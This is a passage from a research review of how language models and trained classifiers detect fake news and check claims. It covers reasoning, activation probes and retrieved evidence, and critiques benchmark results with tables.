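3. An attention layer lets the item and each explanation draw information from each other. For each explanation, this gives a vector for the item as seen in the light of that explanation.
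4. A small network predicts which verdict GPT-3.5 reached from the explanation, which forces ARG to learn what the explanation is arguing for.
5. Another small network predicts whether that verdict was correct. In training, the benchmark's labels supply the answer.
6. A third network, using the same input as the one in step 5, gives the explanation a weight. ARG multiplies the vector from step 3 by this weight, adds the vectors for the two explanations and the item itself, and classifies the sum.

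ARG trains all these parts together, so its loss adds the errors in steps 4 and 5 to the error in the final label. The macro F1 scores were:

| | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with the explanations simply attached | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG without steps 4 and 5 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| ARG without step 5 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| ARG-D, which sees no explanations when tested | 0.771 | 0.778 |

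ARG beats BERT by 3.1 points on Weibo21 and 2.5 on GossipCop, about a fifth of the gap between BERT and the ideal chooser. Attaching the explanations alone gives almost half of that gain. Learning when to trust an explanation, the idea behind step 5, adds 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other, both less than the sampling error of a single score.

The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim that GPT-3.5 combines its reasons badly. GPT-3.5's explanations do contain information that BERT can use. But ARG also trains on thousands of labelled items, from which it learns which explanations to trust. GPT-3.5 may have weighed its reasons poorly, or it may only have lacked the benchmark's criteria for labelling news as fake, and ARG would correct either problem.

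The results for ARG-D support the same conclusion. ARG-D, a version trained to imitate ARG while reading only the item, keeps more than half of the gain. Since it has no reasons to weigh when it judges a new item, much of the benefit must come from better training for BERT.

In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used explanations in a similar way. For each training item, Llama 3 70B received the correct label and wrote both sound and deliberately misleading reasons. A BERT trained on these reasons but given only the news at test time reached a macro F1 of 0.847 on PolitiFact items, compared with 0.814 for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 0.750 for Llama 3 prompted to reason step by step.

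*Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, in which a language model uses collected news reports to argue that a claim is true and then that it is false. The verdict again comes from a trained model, a small encoder that reads both arguments, so the design doesn't test whether the language model could have weighed them itself.

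Hu and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which GPT-3.5 was given BERT's answer and confidence before making the final prediction. This scored 0.757 on Weibo21 and 0.736 on GossipCop, where it did worse than BERT alone.

### Combining reasons without labels

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, combining a model's reasons without using any truth labels. A language model answered 19 questions about each news article, in separate prompts, with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions covered signs of unreliability, such as missing evidence, a sensational title or insults.

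A statistical method then combined the 19 answers into a verdict, using a weight for each question that it estimated from the pattern of answers across many unlabelled articles. A simple majority would have counted all the signs equally and closely related ones twice, problems that can also spoil a vote between BERT and two prompts.

On four datasets of news articles, this label-free method scored 38.3% higher than asking the model directly for a verdict and reached 86.7% of the best trained system's score. If both percentages describe the same average, the direct verdict reached about 63% of the trained system's score, and better weighing closed nearly two thirds of the gap. The label-free method beat the trained system by 63% when the articles came from a different source than the trained system's training data.

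This supports the claim better than ARG does. Maggini and colleagues had put a similar list of cues into a single prompt, leaving the model to weigh them, and gained at most three points on FakeNewsNet. But the two studies used different models and data, and the 19 questions do more than change how the cues are weighed. Most come from a group of web credibility specialists, so they point the model to things it might not have considered on its own.

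### Does more reasoning help?

In 2023, the effect of step-by-step prompting on GPT-3.5 ranged from a ten-point gain to a four-point loss. For the smaller Llama 2 and FLAN-T5 models, *TELLER* found that neither step-by-step prompts nor examples worked better than asking directly. Newer reasoning models are different because their developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering.

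Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, found that this training can hurt. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with ordinary models on four sets of news and claims. Accuracy in percent was as follows, with a row added for a detector that always answers "real":

| | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
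| Always "real" | 50.0 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 67.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.1 | 57.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.7 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 78.9 |

The team's explanation is "over-verification". Reasoning models check more details, and they tend to answer "fake" if any single check fails. Suppose each check wrongly raises doubt about a true story with probability *f*. After *L* independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

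1 − (1 − f)^L.

If each check has a 5% chance (f) of wrongly flagging a true story, three checks wrongly flag 14% of true stories and twelve checks wrongly flag 46%. This increase would explain why gpt-oss-120b does worst, relative to the other models, on the three datasets where most items are real.

The team also tried to measure how much each step of an explanation contributes. They removed one step at a time and used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to calculate how the probability of the final answer changed. In explanations that led to the right verdict, 43% of the steps made that verdict less likely. This is weak evidence of bad weighing, because most of the changes were close to zero, and pure noise around zero would make about half of them negative. The share was also nearly the same, 42%, in explanations that led to wrong verdicts.

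Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 200,000 explanations, keeping only those that led to the right label and whose steps seemed to matter. It reached 68.0% on GossipCop++ and 87.1% on PolitiFact++. The same model trained on 316,000 items with labels but no explanations got 50.5% and 40.5%. Most of the training data came from other collections, so the model trained only on labels may have learned cues that didn't transfer. The one trained on explanations seems to have learned something more general, although GossipCop++ remained hard.

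### Newer models on subtler fakes

The 2026 results in *Many Ways to Be Fake* allow a comparison of reasoning with general progress. The benchmark's 6,798 articles, all fake, come from language models that followed different recipes. Some articles are pure invention, while others start from a true claim and change a detail or place the claim in the wrong context. The models had to answer 0 or 1. These are the percentages of fakes caught among articles that a model had revised repeatedly:

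| | Invented from a topic | False claim expanded | True claim slightly altered | True claim, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 29.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 73.5 | 86.7 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 67.4 | 87.6 | 51.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.4 | 24.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 82.0 | 91.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 91.5 | 94.7 | 66.0 | 65.8 |

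The newer models catch many more fakes even with reasoning turned off or down. Averaged over all six recipes, more reasoning raised the share of fakes caught by Gemini 3 Flash from 70% to 78% but left GPT-5.1's at about 63%. According to the accompanying text, reasoning helped both models, but GPT-5.1 did worse with more reasoning in six of twelve comparisons.

Because the benchmark contains no real articles, over-verification would look like an improvement, and part of the jump between generations could come from a greater readiness to answer "fake". Lai's test on real celebrity news suggests that this doesn't fully explain the gain for Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely called those articles fake. But the two tests used different articles and prompts, so settling the question requires a single test with both real and fake items.

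The drop on subtly altered stories suggests that models sometimes fail before they have any reasons to weigh. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisSpans* by giving 15 models a fake story together with the true story it was based on and asking them to mark the false passages. The data cover 280 fake stories with 1,749 sentences.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, reached an F1 of 0.302 for marking exactly the right words and 0.429 when any overlap counted. Two human annotators scored 0.70 to 0.76 against each other for exact words and about 0.85 for overlap. The models often marked too much text or missed one of several errors in a sentence, and some overlooked that "hoax" in the true story had become "controversy" in the fake one.

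Reasoning helped a little here, raising the exact score of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.286 to 0.302 and that of Qwen3 8B from 0.211 to 0.279, but it made practically no difference for Qwen3 14B. When the models had to classify a marked passage as contradicting the true story or adding something new, reasoning lowered the accuracy of three of the four models tested with and without it.

The models did much better at explaining why a passage was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations had a similarity of 0.80 to the human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. But for this task the researchers told the models which passage was false and in what way. A model that can explain an error when told about it may still fail to notice it on its own. Fluent explanations are therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the right things, and Hu and colleagues' experiments tested that part of their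 claim least.

### Reading the activations instead of the answer

A model might also encode that a claim is false but not use that information in its answer. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a probe could tell true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%.

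Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, applied the idea to fact-checked claims, using eleven models with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. They first gave each model pairs of prompts that contained the same claim but ended in opposite answers, "true" and "false". The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction in the model's internal space. For a new claim, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction and trained a small network to turn the result into a label. They used 200 labelled claims per dataset for training and 100 for testing. Averaged over the eleven models, accuracy in percent was:

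| | AVeriTeC | FACTors | LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 58.7 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted, with examples | 60.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Classifier on activations | 62.3 | 72.4 | 66.6 |

The classifier clearly beats both kinds of prompt on two datasets but barely beats them on AVeriTeC, whose labels depend on evidence from the web. The paper's text reports the largest gains on LIAR, but its table shows them on FACTors, so the table's last two columns may be swapped. Each score has a sampling error of almost five points. Gemma 3 12B, the largest model, gained only one point on LIAR as the table is labeled.

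Barcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode more about truth than they express. But the classifier, like ARG, learned from labelled items. Its input for each claim is effectively a single number, the position along the direction, so it can only learn from the labels where to place one or more cutoffs. The gain may therefore come from a better cutoff between "true" and "false".

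An experiment on logic puzzles shows how large that effect can be. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

Most of that information had reached the model's output. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the pairs correctly 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher. Moving the cutoff, a one-parameter correction, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because they shifted the scores and left the ranking largely unchanged.

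Probes can also pick up recall instead of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject. False answers that come from such associations produce activations much like those of correct answers. A celebrity rumour that the model has read many times could therefore resemble a remembered fact.

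Researchers could separate these explanations by testing one model on GossipCop in three ways: using its stated answer, applying a better cutoff to its scores for "real" and "fake", and training a probe on its activations. If the second method did much better than the first, the model would mostly need a better cutoff. If only the probe did well, the model would be losing information before its output, though the probe might also have learned GossipCop's shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave lopsided answers in *MANTIS*, so even a 2026 model may have a misplaced cutoff.

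## Judging truth with and without retrieved evidence

Better reasoning and better cutoffs can only use information a model already has, and for many claims the deciding fact is in neither the text nor the model's memory. Donald Trump's claim about 700,000 manufacturing jobs, for example, would have read just as naturally with PolitiFact's figure of about 450,000.

Wording does carry some information, because exaggerated claims are false more often than sober ones. Let *p* be the share of true claims among all claims that sound a certain way. A system that sees only the text does best by always giving the more common label for claims of that kind, which is right with probability

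max(p, 1 − p).

If 30% of a group of claims that sound the same are true, the best answer without evidence is "false" for all of them, which is right 70% of the time. More training can improve a system's estimate of the share that are true, but it can't raise accuracy on those claims above 70%. Retrieved evidence can, because it separates the true claims from the false ones.

In the usual benchmark comparison, neither BERT nor GPT-3.5 gets any evidence. This explains why both make many errors, but not why BERT makes fewer. BERT gets closer to the limit because it has estimated *p* from thousands of labelled items. GPT-3.5's memory should, if anything, give it an advantage. Missing evidence could explain part of the gap only if evidence would help a prompted model more than it would help a trained classifier.

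### How far the text alone goes

Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025), in *Too Good to Be True?*, collected 184 English news items. Half were true and came from outlets such as Reuters and BBC News, and half were fakes that sites such as Snopes and FactCheck.org had debunked. They told four language models to ignore any prior knowledge of the events and judge each item only by its text, including its coherence, sourcing and any sensational language.

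The models mostly answered "fake" when they had no evidence to check a story against. All four caught at least 94.6% of the fakes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised only 57.6% of the true items, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 each recognised fewer than 40%.

Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, with 92.9% accuracy. That doesn't show that a model can judge truth from the text alone, because the true items came from professional newsrooms and a model could do well by recognising their style. Llama marked roughly the right false passages in only 42% of the fakes. When Gambarra and colleagues added examples and definitions of several kinds of falsehood, its accuracy dropped to 79%.

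### From a claim to a verdict

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model as evidence. For the manufacturing claim, it could work like this:

1. *Query.* The model turns the claim into a search request, such as "US manufacturing employment January 2017 to February 2020".
2. *Search.* A search engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, called snippets. If the system uses its own database instead, a program turns the query and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by cosine similarity, q · d / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
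3. *Selection.* The model opens some of the pages, or a program keeps the top few documents, and their text goes into the prompt.
4. *Verdict.* The model reads the claim together with the evidence and gives a label.

An error at any step can leave the model without useful evidence or with misleading evidence. Suppose helpful evidence reaches the prompt for a share *r* of the claims and misleading evidence for a share *m*. If the model's accuracy is *v* with helpful evidence, *b* with misleading evidence and *g* with none, its overall accuracy is

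r · v + m · b + (1 − r − m) · g.

This is better than *g*, the accuracy without retrieval, only if

r(v − g) > m(g − b).

With invented values of 0.90 for *v*, 0.65 for *g* and 0.30 for *b*, the model does better without searching unless helpful evidence turns up at least 1.4 times as often as misleading evidence.

*RADAR* (2026), which concerns fake news written by language models, compared a detector with and without retrieval and grouped the articles by how closely the retrieved passages matched them. In the group with the poorest match, the AUC was 0.61 with or without retrieval (0.5 is chance). In the other three groups, retrieval raised the AUC by 9 to 11 points, though never above 0.70.

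### Fact-checks with and without the verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models saw each claim and who had made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". Some models could also search the web. In a separate condition, the team supplied the six most similar entries from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. The macro F1 scores of five models were:

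| | Claim only | Web search | Six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

Without evidence, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, while random guessing among the six ratings would score about 0.16. Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did slightly worse. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38.

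Web search helped the GPT models substantially and made the Gemini models slightly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 replies, so it may have found little useful evidence. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its replies. Much of its 50-point gain could therefore come from finding the published answer, which would not exist for a new claim.

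The summaries made the task easier still, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three results for 96% of the claims, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. Since the models didn't need to reason from evidence to a verdict, the experiment can't support DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that language models are limited by access to the right information and not by how they reason over it. It does show that a model with a good database can recognise claims that someone has already checked, which is useful because false claims often come back. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did badly even at this task.

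Pelrine and colleagues had run a more informative version of this test in 2023, using LIAR-New and only two labels. When they added PolitiFact's full article to the prompt for a score from 0 to 100, GPT-4's macro F1 was 0.986. To remove the verdict, they then had a program delete the last sentence containing "true", "false" or "pants" from each article, along with everything after it. GPT-4 scored 0.907 with the shortened articles. Without any article, it had scored 0.605 with the same prompt and 0.688 with the 0-or-1 prompt.

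The articles help less than these figures suggest, because the figures come from different versions of GPT-4. The scores of 0.986 and 0.907 are from the version available in August 2023, while the scores without an article are from the March version. With the verdict removed, the March version scored 0.787, which is 18 points higher than without an article on the same prompt. The June version scored 0.906. The closest comparison for it is a score of 0.653 without an article, from a prompt that asked for an explanation first, which suggests a gain of about 25 points.

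Both gains are large, so GPT-4 could often draw the right conclusion from evidence. But the evidence came from PolitiFact articles, whose writers had already found the sources, dropped the irrelevant ones and arranged the rest to support a conclusion. Some of the remaining sentences may also have revealed the verdict.

### What ordinary search adds

Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 the more realistic task of finding its own evidence. They ran a January 2024 version with and without a web search tool and published both scores for 24 datasets. These are some of the largest changes in macro F1, in both directions:

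| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IFND (Indian news) | 0.420 | 0.565 |
| Snopes | 0.814 | 0.906 |
| LIAR-New | 0.636 | 0.697 |
| LIAR | 0.507 | 0.448 |
| Twitter15 | 0.665 | 0.577 |
| Rumors | 0.807 | 0.695 |
| PubHealthTab (public health claims) | 0.493 | 0.308 |

Search raised the score on 14 datasets and lowered it on 10, for an average loss of 0.4 points. This is surprising because the team's annotators had judged that at least half of the claims in such datasets can't be properly assessed without search.

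LIAR and LIAR-New are the most useful datasets to compare because both come from PolitiFact and differ mainly in age. Most of LIAR's statements are at least five years older. Search lowered GPT-4's score by about six points on one dataset and raised it by about six on the other. The team didn't test why the results differ, but the age of the claims could be a factor.

Many statements include no date. Suppose a governor said in 2010, "Our state has the highest jobless rate in the region," and was right. A model that searches for this statement in 2024 is likely to find recent figures, and if the state has recovered, the model will answer "false". The evidence and PolitiFact's rating are both accurate, but they apply to different years. PolitiFact also rates a statement on what was known when the speaker made it, so later evidence can contradict the label even when the model has the right year.

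The scores show little sign of this second problem on claims about COVID-19, where it should be worst because researchers learned so much about the disease after the first labels appeared. Search changed the scores by less than two points on five of the seven COVID-19 datasets, but lowered them by 3.0 and 6.6 points on the other two.

Retrieved sources can also be weak. Li, Zhang and Malthouse (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection*, point out that a search for a rumour often returns other sites that repeat it. A model that looks for conflicting reports may find none and conclude that the story is true. Celebrity gossip is especially prone to this because many outlets copy rumours and few investigate them.

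Some of the losses may not be real errors, because a model with more information has more reason to disagree with a label, as the searching model often did on LIAR-New.

### Search with the models of 2026

GPT-4 was an early user of search tools, and newer models do much better with them. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, built a benchmark that gains 1,000 fact-checked claims every quarter, many of them with images or videos. They tested eight models on claims from the first three months of 2026, which none of the models could remember. The search tool left out everything published after the claim, so a model couldn't simply look up the fact-check. Accuracy in percent for six of the models was:

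| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion weights) | 69.8 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2 | 50.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 27 points and GPT-5.2 gained 35. Part of the gain probably comes from models answering "not enough information" less often. That answer always counts as wrong, because half of the claims are acceptable and half are not. GPT-5.2 was also cautious in *LiveFact*. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14 points, but its mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, got slightly worse.

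Gemini 3 Flash was right on 81% of claims about events it couldn't know, so the claims themselves must contain a good deal of information about whether they are true. Fact-checkers rarely publish checks of true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues made most of the acceptable ones by having language models correct false claims. They found that models had no noticeable advantage on the corrected claims. They didn't test a trained classifier, but they warn that some of the corrected claims are wordy or unnatural and that a detector trained on them might exploit this.

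How a system handles the evidence also matters. Two specialised fact-checking systems did no better than a plain search tool when used with the same models. One of them, LOKI, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 89.6% to 52.0%.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied why models that use search still make mistakes. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as a footballer's club or the head of a company, and asked the models whether claims containing the old or new value were accurate. Without search, the models were right on 46% to 58% of the claims they judged, which is close to chance. With search, they were right on 77% to 98%.

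Many of the remaining errors came from models that never opened a page. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, relied on snippets alone in 54% of its searches. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it searched once without opening a page and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In a controlled version of the test with seven model configurations, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when a model opened a page and cited it.

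Models may open pages more often for easier questions, so that comparison doesn't prove that reading prevents errors. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The team gave 50 claims that named an athlete's former club to Google's Gemma 4 31B. When the model had to search, it accepted 14 of them, all without opening a page. When the athlete's Wikipedia page was already in the prompt, it accepted none.

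Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49 claims when given the page. Walters and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured each club at each layer. In the failed cases, the new club ranked ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the model's answer followed the outdated information even though the evidence had affected earlier layers.

### A searching model against a trained classifier

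None of these tests includes a trained classifier. Li and colleagues ran one of the few that do, with GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned BERT on the same 100 news items from each of three datasets. Their system, FactAgent, has GPT-3.5 run up to six checks. It looks for emotive phrasing, language mistakes, implausible content, political slant and an unreliable web address, and it searches for conflicting reports. It then compares the findings with a checklist. For PolitiFact and GossipCop, the search covered only what was online when the item appeared. The F1 scores were:

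| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5, search only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, plausibility check only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| FactAgent, all checks | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Search cut BERT's lead over the language model from 18 points to 13 on GossipCop and from 12 to 7 on PolitiFact. On Snopes, the language model went from two points behind BERT to nine points ahead. Each score has a sampling error of four or five points, so the five-point gains are only suggestive. Even if they are exact, missing evidence accounts for less than a third of the gap on GossipCop. A prompt that asked only whether the story was plausible, without search, closed most of that gap.

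The full FactAgent system scored higher than BERT on all three datasets, but it had other advantages besides search. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, BERT saw only the headline, while FactAgent also saw the publisher's web address and the date. FactAgent could also consult a database of addresses that had carried verified real or fake news, which is much the same information that a classifier can learn from labels. Its lead on those two datasets was only three or four items in 100.

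FactAgent's performance may not hold up elsewhere. In *MRAFnd*'s comparison, it scored a macro F1 of 0.702 on GossipCop, below the 0.765 and 0.748 that BERT reached in two other studies, though the test items differ, so the comparison is rough. *MRAFnd*'s own method retrieves five similar news items without labels so that a model can notice recycled storylines. Removing this step lowered the method's score by 3.3 points on a Weibo dataset, but even with retrieval it reached only 0.725 on GossipCop.

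Several older trained systems also take retrieved documents as part of their input. *Verify as You Go* (2026) compares seven evidence-based systems with language models that search. On PolitiFact items, EHIAN, a trained network from 2021, has precision, recall and F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.68. The scores of WebGLM, a language model with web access, are nearly the same, between 0.60 and 0.66. The paper's own system, in which GPT-4 refines its query and searches again, did better than both.

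*RoE-FND* (2025) reports a similar result on three datasets of fact-checked claims. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which were not trained on the task but could consult similar past cases, outperformed trained systems that read evidence.

So prompted models don't seem to trail trained classifiers when both have evidence, and they may make better use of it. However, the trained systems in *RoE-FND* date from 2018 to 2023, and in each of these papers the researchers designed their prompts to show their own method at its best. None of these studies tested one current language model and one current classifier on the same items, each with and without the same documents, so we can't tell from them how much missing evidence contributes to the gap.
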